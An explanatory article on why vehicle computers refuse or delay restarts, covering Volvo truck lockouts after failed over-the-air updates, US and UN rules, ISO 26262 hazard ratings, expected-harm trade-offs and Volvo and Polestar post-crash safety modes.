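# Why a vehicle's computer may refuse or ignore a driver's command to restart

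## What happens when a driver presses start

In most modern cars and trucks, the start button sends a request to an electronic controller rather than powering the starter motor. Software in the controller determines whether the vehicle starts at once, starts after some seconds, or does not start, in some cases until a technician has worked on it. Engineers build in these refusals mainly for safety, because a vehicle that has crashed, developed a fault or brought itself to a stop can be more dangerous running than standing still. But in some places, such as a live traffic lane, a vehicle that will not move is more dangerous.

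Trucks from Volvo and its sister brand Mack can receive software updates by radio (over-the-air updates), and a failed update can stop them from starting. According to Volvo's workshop bulletin *No Start Condition After Over The Air Programing* (19 March 2026), the vehicle's electronic control unit blocks the starter relay, the switch that feeds the starter motor, as soon as the update begins to program. If the update then ends in what Volvo terms a critical failure, the relay stays blocked and the engine will not crank when the driver tries to start it. Volvo calls this condition "Safe State", and it lasts until someone uses Premium Tech Tool, the company's workshop software, to release it.

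The bulletin applies to all Volvo and Mack models from model year 2021 onward. Volvo (2025) issued nearly the same instructions under the same title on 22 August 2025, and an older copy of Volvo's text has a print date of 31 May 2022. The March 2026 edition adds a separate release procedure for some models. For almost four years, the company has kept both the block and the requirement for a workshop tool.

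In safety engineering, a *safe state* is a condition of a vehicle, or of one of its systems, in which the risk from a fault is acceptably low. A parked truck whose controller may hold half-written software is plausibly in a safe state if it stays still with its starter disabled. The same truck stopped across a railway line would not be safe in the ordinary sense, so whether a state is safe depends on where the vehicle is as well as on what has failed. Engineers use a scale from ASIL A to ASIL D to grade how rigorously they must guard against each hazard.

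While the update runs, the block works as an *interlock*, a condition that must hold before the controller carries out a command. The interlock most drivers know is that the brake pedal must be pressed. In the trucks, the condition is effectively that no update is in progress. Most interlocks depend only on current conditions, so a driver who forgot the brake pedal only needs to press it and try again.

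After a critical failure, the refusal continues even though the update is over. This is a *lockout*, a refusal that persists after the event that caused it until something or someone resets it. The control unit blocks the relay when the update begins and evidently lifts the block only if the update ends well. The block may come first because a controller that froze halfway through the update might be unable to impose one afterwards. Volvo gives no reason for the design, so this explanation is an inference from the sequence it describes.

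A temporary lockout clears by itself or when the driver resets it. A permanent lockout can be cleared only by a technician, however long the repair takes. The truck's lockout is permanent in this sense, although releasing it takes only a few steps on a screen. The lockout that held British commuter trains on 9 August 2019 was also permanent.

A *reset* ends a lockout. In Volvo's procedure, the technician goes past the stored fault codes to a test called "vehicle in safe state", then follows a series of on-screen steps. The technician presses the release only if everything checks out, and the status should then read "Inactive". The reset only permits a restart, so the engine stays off until somebody presses start.

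Volvo describes no way for the driver to *override* the lockout, meaning to give a command that takes priority over what the machine is doing. A driver who needs to move the truck ten metres out of a loading bay cannot accept the risk and crank the engine anyway. The technician's release is a reset rather than an override because it follows a check and removes the lockout, instead of forcing the engine to start while the lockout is active.

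### From the button to the starter motor

A start request in a typical push-button car with an automatic gearbox takes roughly the path below. The details differ between manufacturers, and controllers often run several checks at once.

1. The driver presses the button. It closes a small switch that carries only a signal, and the controller confirms that the signal is a genuine press and not electrical noise. Some buttons contain two contacts so that the controller can compare them.
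2. The controller looks for the key. Antennas in the cabin send out a short-range radio signal, and the key replies with a code.
3. The controller reads the gear position. For an ordinary start the gearbox must be in Park or Neutral.
4. It reads the brake pedal switch. In a car with a manual gearbox a clutch pedal switch often does the same job.
5. It looks for stored faults or flags that forbid a start, such as a record of a crash or, in Volvo's trucks, a failed update.
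6. If every condition holds, the controller energises the starter relay. The starter motor turns the engine, and the controller releases the relay once the engine runs by itself.

An electric car has no starter motor. The last step in starting it is to close the high-voltage contactors, heavy switches that connect the battery pack to the motor electronics. The electronics contain large capacitors, and the first rush of current into them could weld the contacts together. The controller therefore connects the battery through a resistor first, waits for the voltage in the electronics to rise close to that of the battery, and then closes the main contactors. The car shows that it is ready, but it does not move until the driver selects a gear and presses the accelerator.

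Volvo's block acts on the last of these steps, so the truck will not crank even if the key, gear and pedal conditions are all met.

The computer allows a start only if every check passes. Each added check can prevent some dangerous starts, but it also blocks some harmless ones. If a start depends on *n* independent checks and each wrongly reports a problem with probability *p*, the chance of a needless refusal is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *n* times *p* when *p* is small. With five checks that each err once in 10,000 starts, a car with no fault would refuse about one start in 2,000. These figures are only an illustration, and real faults are seldom independent, since a weak battery can disturb several sensors at once.

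### The starter interlock in US law

US law requires the simplest of these checks, the one on gear position. Under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 102, which covers passenger cars, multi-purpose vehicles, trucks and buses, the engine starter of a vehicle with an automatic transmission "shall be inoperative" when the transmission is in a forward or reverse drive position (FindLaw's text, current to 2 January 2025). One stated purpose is to keep the driver from engaging the starter in gear. A vehicle started that way may lurch forward or back before the driver is ready.

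The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has confirmed in a legal opinion that no federal safety standard requires a starter interlock on vehicles with manual gearboxes. If a manual car won't start until the driver presses the clutch pedal, the manufacturer chose to design it that way.

In 1988, a manufacturer was building school buses with the required gear interlock and a push-button at the driver's seat that bypassed it. A driver who held the button with one hand and turned the key with the other could start the bus in gear. The manufacturer defended the button as "an emergency feature, not intended to be used for routine engine starts". The California Highway Patrol objected that this defense read the standard as banning only unintentional starts in gear. Jones (1988), then NHTSA's chief counsel, agreed with the Highway Patrol that a starter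 is not inoperative if it works when the driver uses two controls, whatever the manufacturer intends the second control for. She referred the matter to the agency's enforcement office.

The manufacturer had added an override, and NHTSA ruled it out. The button could help if, for instance, a bus stalled on a railway crossing with a gear switch that wrongly indicated Drive. But a driver who can reach the button could also press it when there is no emergency, and children may be standing in front of a school bus. Jones based her answer on the wording of the standard, which she noted allowed no exceptions at that time, and did not weigh these risks against each other.

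The exceptions in the 2025 text all concern what the vehicle may do automatically. Once the driver has switched on the propulsion system, the engine may stop and restart automatically in any forward gear, as it does in many cars at traffic lights. It must not stop automatically in reverse. If it has stopped in a forward gear and the driver then selects reverse, it must restart at once if the driver's foot is on the brake and stay off otherwise. Hybrids have more freedom, provided that they can drive without the engine and that an engine start at steady speed does not make the vehicle accelerate. Software may therefore start an engine in gear where the driver may not. This difference makes sense because the rule guards against starts that catch the driver unprepared, and a driver waiting at a light in Drive expects the car to move off.

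NHTSA's proposed rule, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (March 2026), would exempt vehicles that no human can drive from the standard's requirement to display the selected gear, on the ground that nobody aboard could misread it. The proposal would not change the starter interlock requirement.

### Why a refusal can look like a breakdown

From the driver's seat, a press that produces nothing is hard to interpret. Four different things may have happened.

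The controller may have *refused* the request, meaning that it registered a valid command but did not start the vehicle because a required condition was not met. This happens, for example, when a car is in Drive or a truck is in Volvo's Safe State. The driver's next step depends on whether an interlock or a lockout prevented the start. Moving the lever to Park satisfies the gear check, but pressing the button again will not start a locked-out truck.

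The vehicle's computer may have *ignored* the press as an invalid input. If the press is too brief or the button's two contacts give conflicting signals, the software does not register a command, even though the driver believes the car has refused one.

The start may be *delayed*. A cold diesel engine may need to heat its glow plugs before it cranks, and an electric car needs time to power up its high-voltage circuit. The vehicle will carry out the request, but a driver who sees no response may press again. In some designs, the second press is a command to switch off.

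A start may also be impossible because a part is broken or the battery is flat. The starter motor may then fail to turn even if the controller allows the start.

In practice, refusals and broken parts are not always easy to separate. If the brake pedal switch fails, the controller receives no signal that the pedal is pressed and refuses to start the vehicle. A defect has caused the refusal, so the usual remedy of pressing the brake doesn't work. A good dashboard message can help, but only to the extent that the controller can distinguish a failed switch from an unpressed pedal. Volvo's lockout is similarly ambiguous. A truck that will not crank after an update looks much like one with a failed starter, so a driver or roadside mechanic could replace the starter without fixing the problem.

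Theft immobilisers also prevent an engine from starting when the key's electronic code does not match, but they are meant to stop thieves, not to keep a vehicle in a safe condition.

### What the UN requires after a failed update

Volvo's lockout resembles one of two remedies that international rules allow. Regulation 156 (UN, 2021), which entered into force on 22 January 2021, sets software requirements that manufacturers must meet to get a new vehicle type approved in countries that apply the regulation. The United States does not apply it, so it does not explain why a truck sold there behaves as it does, but it shows what result regulators elsewhere consider acceptable.

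It defines a safe state much as engineers do, as an operating mode after a failure "without an unreasonable level of risk". The manufacturer must ensure that, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle can either restore the affected systems to their previous software version or "be placed into a safe state". The manufacturer chooses which. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, listed only the return to the previous version among his examples of the requirements. The driver can drive away in a vehicle that has returned to its old software, but a vehicle in a safe state may have to stay where it is.

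The regulation also requires that, before an update starts, the vehicle has enough power to finish it, with enough in reserve to restore the old version or reach the safe state. If an update could affect safety, technical means must ensure that the vehicle is in a suitable condition before the update runs. If an update might be unsafe while the vehicle is moving, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent driving during the update and keep the driver from using any function that would endanger the vehicle or the update. Blocking the starter would serve both aims, since cranking an engine sharply lowers the battery voltage and a controller that loses power while rewriting its memory may not recover.

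The over-the-air requirements do not limit how long a safe state may last or specify who must be able to end it. They therefore allow a permanent lockout. The manufacturer must show that the "vehicle user" can learn beforehand what the update does, how long it should take and which functions will be unavailable, and can learn afterwards whether it succeeded. But the definition of a vehicle user includes the owner, a fleet manager's employee and an authorised technician as well as the driver. A fleet office could therefore receive notice that an update failed while the driver, whose truck will not start, receives none.

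The requirements described here come from the regulation's 2021 text. Amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 (UN, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarised the proposal behind them as a change to software identification numbers, the codes that link a vehicle's software to its approvals.

### Who is driving when the vehicle stops

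So far the person pressing start has also been the driver. With automation, that person may do only some of the driving, or none of it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Within these levels, three broad arrangements matter for restarts.

With *driver assistance* (levels 1 and 2), the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a human supervises throughout and remains the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate approval rules for the more capable of these systems, termed "driver control assistance systems" in its title. If the car stops, the driver is responsible for getting it moving again.

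In *automated driving with a driver on call* (level 3), the system does all of the driving under set conditions, for instance on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat is allowed to look away from the road but must be ready to respond to a transition demand, the system's request to take over. If no one responds, or if a severe failure occurs, the system stops the vehicle in a minimum risk manoeuvre. Someone then has to get the car moving again, and the person best placed to do so may be asleep or ill, or may have only just stopped watching a film.

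*Driverless operation* (level 4, and in principle level 5) does not require anyone in the vehicle to take over. A level 4 vehicle is confined to certain areas or conditions; a level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere a human could, but none exists. NHTSA describes an automated driving system as hardware and software that can perform all the moment-to-moment tasks of driving on a sustained basis. Vehicles with such a system and no steering wheel or pedals were not on sale to consumers in March 2026, according to NHTSA, although manufacturers and ride-hailing operators had put some into service locally. A passenger in one of these vehicles cannot drive it out of the way. To restart, the vehicle must rely on its own software, staff who come to the scene, or remote assistants, who advise the software but do not steer or brake the vehicle themselves.

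## How safety standards weigh a refusal against a restart

Engineers decide which conditions will make a vehicle refuse a restart years before a driver, a remote assistant or the vehicle's own software requests one. Many carmakers make these decisions using ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard on functional safety, which means keeping the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems acceptably low. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the early design stage, in which engineers define the system, analyse its hazards, rate the risk of each, and then write a functional safety concept that sets out what the system must do about them.

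Engineers treat wrongly refusing to restart and wrongly restarting as separate hazards. They work out how rigorously to guard against each one instead of comparing the two directly.

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) applies the full method, using the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, to the electronics that turn pedal movement into motor torque in an electric car. The researchers worked at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, on a project with NHTSA. The paper's requirements are illustrations and not NHTSA policy. Because this system determines whether an electric car moves at all, the paper shows how engineers handle both unwanted movement and failure to move.

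### From a hazard to a safe state

Becker and colleagues limited their analysis to the accelerator pedal assembly, the control module that calculates torque and the power electronics that feed the motor. They excluded the brakes and the battery and assumed that these work correctly.

To find hazards, the researchers applied seven guide words, including "loss of function", "not requested" and "locked function", to each of 19 system functions, and identified 132 malfunctions. They also used systems theoretic process analysis, in which analysts take each command a controller can give and look for situations where giving or withholding it would be dangerous. For example, whether the controller should open the high-voltage contactors depends on whether the car has detected a crash and on the state of the high-voltage interlock loop, a low-power circuit that breaks when a high-voltage connector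 is disconnected.

The two searches led to seven hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, plus a special case for a car at standstill.

| Hazard | ASIL |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled propulsion | D |
| Uncontrolled propulsion from standstill | B |
| Insufficient propulsion | C |
| Movement in an unintended direction | C |
| Loss or reduction of propulsion, or stalling | D |
| Insufficient deceleration | C |
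| Driver's command overrides an active safety system | D |
| Electric shock | B |

Analysts base each rating on three judgements about every driving situation they consider. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure* runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. Becker and colleagues gave E4 to a situation that takes up more than 10% of operating time and E2 to one that takes up about 1%. *Controllability* runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and covers what the driver, passengers and bystanders can do to avoid harm.

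A lookup table in the standard converts the three classes into a rating. The ratings in the table follow the sum of the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM (quality management), which means a carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. A hazard that would injure nobody gets no ASIL.

Becker and colleagues rated uncontrolled propulsion at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic as E4 for exposure, S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. For loss of propulsion above 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with poor visibility and a slippery road, they kept S3 and C3 but chose E2 because the situation is much rarer, which gives ASIL B.

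The team considered 69 situations, and a hazard's overall rating is the worst it receives in any of them. Loss of propulsion is therefore D overall, although it rates far lower in many places. In stop-and-go city traffic it rates only QM, because the car behind would hit at low speed, and in a car park its severity is S0. Uncontrolled propulsion in a car park with good visibility and few pedestrians rates B, because the car could run somebody over. In a car park, the method therefore gives weight only to preventing unwanted movement.

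The list has no separate entry for a refused restart. The closest entry is loss of propulsion or stalling, but its D rating does not apply here. A D rating requires E4 exposure, and drivers spend far less than a tenth of their time stranded in dangerous places. Becker and colleagues suggest rating a feature only over the situations in which it operates. Their example is hill hold, which works only at standstill and so would need to meet B instead of D for uncontrolled propulsion. The same reasoning would apply to the logic that permits a start, since it also acts mainly at standstill.

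Each hazard then becomes a *safety goal* with the same ASIL. The goal for lost propulsion is to mitigate any loss that slows the car faster than a certain rate, which the study leaves to the manufacturer.

To meet the goals, engineers choose safe states. Becker and colleagues list seven that carmakers commonly use:

1. The car disregards torque requests from other systems, such as adaptive cruise control.
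2. Torque stays at or below its level just before the fault.
3. Torque builds up more slowly when the driver presses the accelerator.
4. The car drives without accelerator input, at a limited speed somewhat above walking pace.
5. The motor gives only the torque that it would give with the pedal released.
6. The motor gives no torque.
7. The high-voltage circuit disconnects from the battery.

The developer tries to keep as much of the system available as safety allows, so zero torque is only for hazards that the milder states cannot handle.

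Several of these safe states reduce or remove drive, as does the hazard of lost propulsion. Becker and colleagues point to two differences: the system enters a safe state in a controlled way, and the driver gets a warning and can act on it. Both help a driver who is rolling at 80 km/h and can steer for the hard shoulder, but they help much less when the car has already stopped across a lane and the driver can do little except get out.

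The last step is to set the *fault tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened. The system has to detect the fault and reach its safe state within that time. Becker and colleagues would set the interval from industry data or, where none exist, require the system to react as fast as its technology can. They report that some companies use 200 milliseconds when a control module can no longer control its torque command. A car at 100 km/h covers about 5.6 metres in that time. They give a condition for leaving the safe state after a crash, but no deadline.

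### Rating a wrongful restart and a wrongful refusal

The example below, which is illustrative and not from a published assessment, rates two malfunctions of the same electric car. In one, the controller loses its record of a crash and reconnects the battery to damaged high-voltage wiring. In the other, the controller records a crash that never happened and refuses to restart an undamaged car stopped in a live motorway lane.

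| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-energising a damaged car | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |
| Refusing a restart in a live lane | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

S3 is easy to defend in both rows. Damaged high-voltage wiring can electrocute someone or start a fire, and a motorway-speed collision with a stationary car can kill people in both cars.

The standard's guidance lets analysts rate exposure by frequency as well as by share of driving time. By frequency, E1 covers situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, and E2 covers those they meet a few times a year. E1 suits a crash that breaks open high-voltage wiring, because few drivers ever have one. E2 for the live lane is more cautious than the evidence strictly requires, since most drivers go years without a true breakdown. But a driver may also need to restart after a stall at a junction on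 a fast road, or after an automated stop, and an analyst who is unsure would normally choose the higher class.

C3 applies where fewer than 90% of people could avoid the harm. A rescuer can't see voltage and has no chance to react after touching a live part. The case for C3 is weaker for the stopped car. Its occupants can do little, but approaching drivers can often steer around it. On a straight road in daylight, more than 90% probably would, so C2 would be the better rating. C3 is reasonable at night, or when a driver following a lorry sees the stopped car only as the lorry swerves.

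| Change to one rating | Re-energising a damaged car | Refusing a restart in a live lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | B |
| Exposure one class higher | B | C |
| Controllability C2 instead of C3 | QM | A |
| Severity S2 instead of S3 | QM | A |

Changing one judgement by one step changes the result by one level. If an analyst rated the damaged car E2 and the live lane C2, the wrongful restart would be rated B and the wrongful refusal A, reversing the order. Becker and colleagues rated electric shock B. They considered three situations, including a person handling high-voltage wires while the car is on, and the worst one determines the rating.

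Analysts do disagree by this much in practice. Some on Becker's team disagreed on exposure and controllability, and their resulting ASILs differed for insufficient propulsion and insufficient deceleration. US crash databases can support a severity rating, and recordings of everyday driving could support an exposure rating, but there are no public statistics on controllability. The standard bases controllability on what average drivers can do, but it does not define their ability. Becker and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people judge rare events badly. Both situations in the example are rare, so a one-level difference between them is weak evidence about which error is worse.

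An undisputed ASIL B rating for the wrongful refusal would require the carmaker to guard more rigorously against a false crash signal than against a lost crash record, but it would not mean that the car should restart. The car has to meet both safety goals at once, often with the same sensors and memory. If the engineers cannot show that the parts serving two goals are independent, the higher ASIL applies to all of them.

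### A comparison of expected harm

An ASIL does not depend on how likely a particular car is to have a dangerous fault when someone presses start. That likelihood is part of a simple expected-harm comparison, which ISO 26262 does not include.

Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous fault, *F* the harm to expect from restarting with the fault, and *W* the harm to expect from staying put. Restarting is better when

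*p* × *F* < *W*,

or, put differently, when *p* is below *W* / *F*.

The following figures are invented, and harm is measured in expected deaths. Suppose restarting with a dangerous fault has a 1 in 20 chance of killing someone, so *F* is 0.05. Suppose also that the chance of such a fault after a minor collision is 1 in 100.

| Where the car stands | *W* | Restart is better if *p* is below | Better choice at *p* = 0.01 |
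|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | Stay put |
| Level crossing, train coming, everyone out of the car | 0.01 | 0.2 | Restart |
| Level crossing, train coming, people still inside | 0.5 | Any value | Restart |

In the car park, the expected harm of restarting is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, which is 50 times that of staying. The refusal is clearly right, though the driver loses an afternoon and perhaps the price of a tow.

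With people trapped in a car on the crossing, restarting is the better choice even if the fault is certain, since its expected harm is 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 expected from staying put. If everyone has got out, the remaining danger is mostly to people on the train and bystanders. Restarting is still better at *p* = 0.01, but at *p* = 0.5 its expected harm is 0.025, and leaving the car where it is becomes the better choice.

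The formula leaves out two risks on a crossing. The first is that a restart may fail to move the car. If the chance of driving clear is *q*, the condition becomes *p* × *F* < *q* × *W*, so an even chance of driving clear halves the limit. The second is that the driver has to be in the car to move it and may still be there when the train arrives. People should therefore get out first, even if the condition for a restart is met.

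A self-test can change whether a refusal or a restart is the better choice by lowering *p*. Suppose the test finds 99 of every 100 dangerous faults and never fails a car that has none. After a pass, the probability of a fault drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. That is below the car park's limit of 1 in 5,000, so a restart becomes the better choice even there.

The hardest part in practice is that neither the controller nor the driver has all the numbers. The controller can estimate *p* from its sensors and tests but usually has no data on *W*, because it cannot detect an approaching train. The driver can see the train but cannot measure the insulation of a high-voltage cable. A fixed lockout in effect applies the same value of *W* wherever the car stops.

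### How the vehicle enforces a refusal

A controller that has failed may also fail to switch itself off, so designers give part of that job to an independent monitor. Becker and colleagues list *three-level monitoring* as a defence against a control module that demands too much torque. Usually, the first level calculates the torque, the second checks the result with a separate and often simpler calculation, and the third uses another chip to help check that the processor works.

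That chip can use a technique called a quizzer. At fixed intervals, it sends the processor a set of inputs for which it already has the right answer. A correct answer within the time limit confirms that the processor is healthy. A wrong answer triggers a protective action, such as switching off the power electronics so that the motor receives no current. The chip only needs to be able to cut the power and doesn't have to calculate the correct torque.

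The monitor cannot protect anyone if it has failed unnoticed or if the same fault disables both it and the processor. Becker and colleagues require that a power failure in one redundant part not cut power to the other. They also include a shutdown test to check that the system can still cut torque. A car can run this test safely while parked, but doing so on a motorway is unlikely to be safe.

Many of the checks run when the driver switches the car on. The system tests its memory and processor, then the pedal sensor, the motor position sensor and the links between the modules. Under the study's requirements, the control module may not send a torque command until the link to the power electronics has passed its test. If the link fails, the car goes to zero torque and a red warning light comes on, which the driver experiences as a refusal to start.

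After a crash, the control module must open the high-voltage contactors. If the interlock loop reports a fault without a crash, the contactors open only below a speed that the manufacturer sets. Above that speed, the car keeps its power and shows an amber warning, because a sudden loss of drive in moving traffic could be worse than a loose connector. This rule is a rough version of the expected-harm comparison, with speed used in place of *W*. Speed is a poor substitute once the car has stopped, because the rule treats a car in a garage the same as one on a railway line.

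Once the contactors open, they must stay open until the system confirms that the high-voltage circuit is sound. Becker and colleagues mention successful self-checks and the removal of faults as ways to confirm this. The lockout is therefore temporary if the car can complete the check alone, but otherwise lasts until a technician repairs the circuit and clears the record.

For a lockout to outlast the run cycle, the controller has to write it to memory that keeps its contents without power. A typical sequence runs as follows:

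1. The monitor detects a fault and cuts torque or opens the contactors.
2. The controller stores the fault.
3. The driver switches the car off, and the ordinary working memory loses its contents.
4. At the next start, the controller reads the stored fault before it connects the battery or permits torque.
5. It runs the self-test for that fault. A pass clears the lockout, and the car can start if the driver requests it. After a failure, the lockout stays.

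The controller has to keep a record of some faults after the car is switched off because the evidence for them does not last. A crash, for example, lasts a fraction of a second. When the driver switches the car on again, the acceleration sensor reads the same as in any parked car, although the damage is still there. Without a stored record, the controller would treat the car as undamaged.

Other faults appear only under load, heat or vibration. A cracked connector may pass a test while the vehicle is standing still, then lose contact again when it hits a pothole. If switching off cleared every fault, drivers would also learn to cycle the power until the warning went away.

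Storing a fault makes a false alarm worse for the driver. A brief communication error that clears at the next start delays the driver a few seconds, but the same error stored until a technician removes it means a tow. A sensible design stores a lockout only where the next self-test cannot measure the dangerous condition directly. A lockout caused by a lost link between two modules can usually clear by itself, because the controller can test the link again. Volvo's block after a failed software update is a better candidate for storage, since a controller with half-written software may not be able to test itself reliably.

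A car can store a fault code without blocking a restart. Becker and colleagues require the car to log when it detected a fault and how long it took to reach the safe state, and to keep these data until authorised staff read them. The log helps a workshop find out why a start failed, even if the lockout has since cleared.

### Functions whose loss is itself dangerous

For some functions, such as steering, switching off only replaces one danger with another. Becker describes related work for NHTSA on electric power steering and on steer-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. If a steer-by-wire system switched itself off in a bend because of a fault, the driver could no longer steer. The system must therefore keep working after a first fault, at least until the car has stopped.

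Engineers call this *fault tolerance*, and ISO lists guidance on it among the main changes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. Fault tolerance usually requires a second sensor, processor or power supply that can take over. The requirements then specify how much of the function must remain after each failure, as well as what the system must prevent.

In Becker and colleagues' accelerator pedal example, a car that loses one of its two pedal sensors still drives but responds more slowly, and an amber light comes on. If both fail, the car can move at a limited speed without pedal input, and a red light comes on. If the brake pedal sensor fails as well, the motor still gives the torque it would give with the accelerator released, which in many cars is enough to creep forward. A driver who lost all three sensors on a level crossing could still have some chance of clearing the rails.

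The backup for the 12-volt supply, which powers the control electronics, only has to last longer than the longest fault tolerant time interval. That may be enough time to reach a safe state but not to drive home. If the supply itself fails, the car goes to zero torque.

A carmaker could write a similar requirement for restarts, such as that a car with a suspected fault must still be able to move 50 metres at walking pace. This would work well for a doubtful pedal sensor, because low torque limits what a wrong signal can do. It would help much less after a crash, because an electric car normally needs the same battery voltage at low speed as at high speed, so a torque limit doesn't protect a rescuer who touches a damaged cable. This is one reason why high-voltage lockouts tend to stop a car from moving at all, whereas a car with a pedal fault can still drive slowly.

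### A refusal that works as designed

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It does not cover how well those systems perform when nothing is broken. It also excludes electric shock and fire unless a malfunction of these systems directly causes them. For example, if a battery is crushed in a crash and burns while every controller is working correctly, the fire is outside the standard.

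A car that refuses to restart because its crash sensor sent a false signal has malfunctioned. But a car can also refuse to restart when every part works as specified. For example, the sensor may correctly measure a light bump, and the software may correctly apply a rule that any bump of that strength prevents a restart. If the car is standing on a level crossing, that specification is wrong for the situation.

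Problems of this kind fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines that safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in what the designers specified for the vehicle, or in the specification or performance of a component. Designers fix such a problem by changing the design, for instance by raising the threshold at which the vehicle treats a bump as a crash, or by allowing one short move after a self-test. A second crash sensor would not help, because it would detect the same bump.

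The forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), explicitly separated the two standards by excluding faults that ISO 26262 covers. It also covered hazards from misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee. A plausible example is a driver who mistakes a lockout for a breakdown and stays in the car pressing the button.

The later standard is not meant for functions of existing systems whose design and testing methods are well established and trusted, such as airbags and stability control, which ISO gives as examples. A carmaker could argue that a starter interlock or a crash cut-off is equally well established. If that argument held, neither standard would cover a refusal to restart on a level crossing when the system had followed its specification, and no one would have to examine the refusal unless the law required it or the carmaker decided to.

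Both standards are under revision. The 2018 text of ISO 26262, its second edition, added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles. Work on a new version of Part 3 began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, and its working title has changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production, operation and service, was still a working draft in June 2026, while ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, has a draft ballot scheduled for 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL Solutions expected no official release before 2027.

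The revision of ISO 21448 started later, on 14 October 2025 according to DIN. ISO's French catalogue entry for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists it as an approved project that will replace the 2022 text.

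## Cars that shut down after a crash

After a crash, cars made by Volvo Cars and its affiliated brand Polestar enter a lockout called *safety mode*. Most versions let the driver attempt a reset on the spot, but only to move the car a short distance out of danger, and the reset fails if the car's own check finds a problem.

According to Volvo's *Safety mode* page for the S60, a saloon with a combustion engine, the lockout begins when a collision may have damaged a vital function such as the fuel lines, the brakes or safety-system sensors. The car does not have to confirm any damage first. Polestar's *Safety mode* page for the electric Polestar 2 has almost the same list, but with the high-voltage system in place of the fuel lines.

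If the display and electrical system still work after the crash, the driver sees a warning symbol and the message "Safety mode See Owner's manual". Otherwise, the driver cannot tell whether the computer is blocking a restart or the car is too damaged to start.

### One short move

In a manual for a combustion car, Volvo gives the driver this procedure:

1. Look over the car, and check for leaking fuel and for any smell of it. Go on only if the damage is minor and there is no leak.
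2. Switch the car off.
3. Try to start it. This first attempt sets off a check of the car's systems, which can take up to a minute.
4. When the "System check, wait" message disappears, try to start the car again.
5. If the display reports that the car is in normal mode, move it carefully out of the dangerous position, and no further than necessary.

If the safety mode message stays on, the driver must not drive the car or have it towed on its wheels, and must call a recovery service. Volvo describes going through these steps once, to move the car once, and does not specify how many times a driver may try again after a failed check.

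The driver can request a reset but can't override the lockout, because the car can still reject the request. The lockout is temporary if the car passes the check and permanent if it fails. Volvo wants a workshop to inspect the car even if it passes.

The procedure takes time, which is dangerous when the car has stopped in traffic. On a motorway lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 17 would come up behind the stationary car during a one-minute check. The driver may also have to get out in that traffic to look for a leak. A driverless car has nobody aboard to make that inspection, which mattered when one moved after a crash in San Francisco in 2023.

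Electric cars differ more from one another than combustion cars do. Volvo's *Starting and moving the vehicle when it is in safety mode* gives the same sequence for the EX40, without the fuel check. Polestar's instructions for the Polestar 2, published under the same title, are practically identical.

In the Volvo EX90, the driver exits safety mode through the centre display. Volvo's *Safety mode* page advises people not to stay in the car while the mode is active, except to move it out of danger. The car runs a check when the driver tries to exit, and it stays in safety mode if the check fails. According to Volvo's *Collision response*, whether the driver can try to exit depends on how severe the collision was.

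Volvo's *EX30 2026 (25w17) User Manual* (2025) gives no procedure for taking the car out of safety mode, which a severe enough collision triggers. The owner cannot drive a car in this mode and must have it assessed and repaired. The manual does allow a driver to move the car after a severe collision if it is an acute traffic hazard and "if the state of the car allows it". This exception therefore seems to help only drivers whose cars have not entered safety mode.

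| Car | Power | How the driver can leave safety mode | Ban on restarting if there is a smell of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60, XC60 | Combustion engine, some hybrid | Restart and self-check | Yes |
| Polestar 1 | Plug-in hybrid | Reset and restart | Yes |
| Volvo EX40, Polestar 2 | Electric | Restart and self-check | No |
| Volvo EX90 | Electric | Centre display and self-check | No |
| Volvo EX30 | Electric | No procedure | No |

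### Why a smell of fuel rules out a restart

Volvo's *Safety mode* page for the XC60 forbids a restart "under any circumstance" if the car smells of fuel, and tells the driver to leave the car at once. The rule makes no exception for a car stopped in a fast lane or on a level crossing. Polestar keeps the ban for the Polestar 1, which has a petrol engine as well as electric motors.

Neither company explains the ban, but it may be absolute because petrol vapour could be far more concentrated near the leak than around the driver. People can smell petrol at roughly one part per million in air, while the vapour burns once it reaches about 1.4% of the air, or 14,000 parts per million. A driver can therefore smell a leak long before the air around them can ignite.

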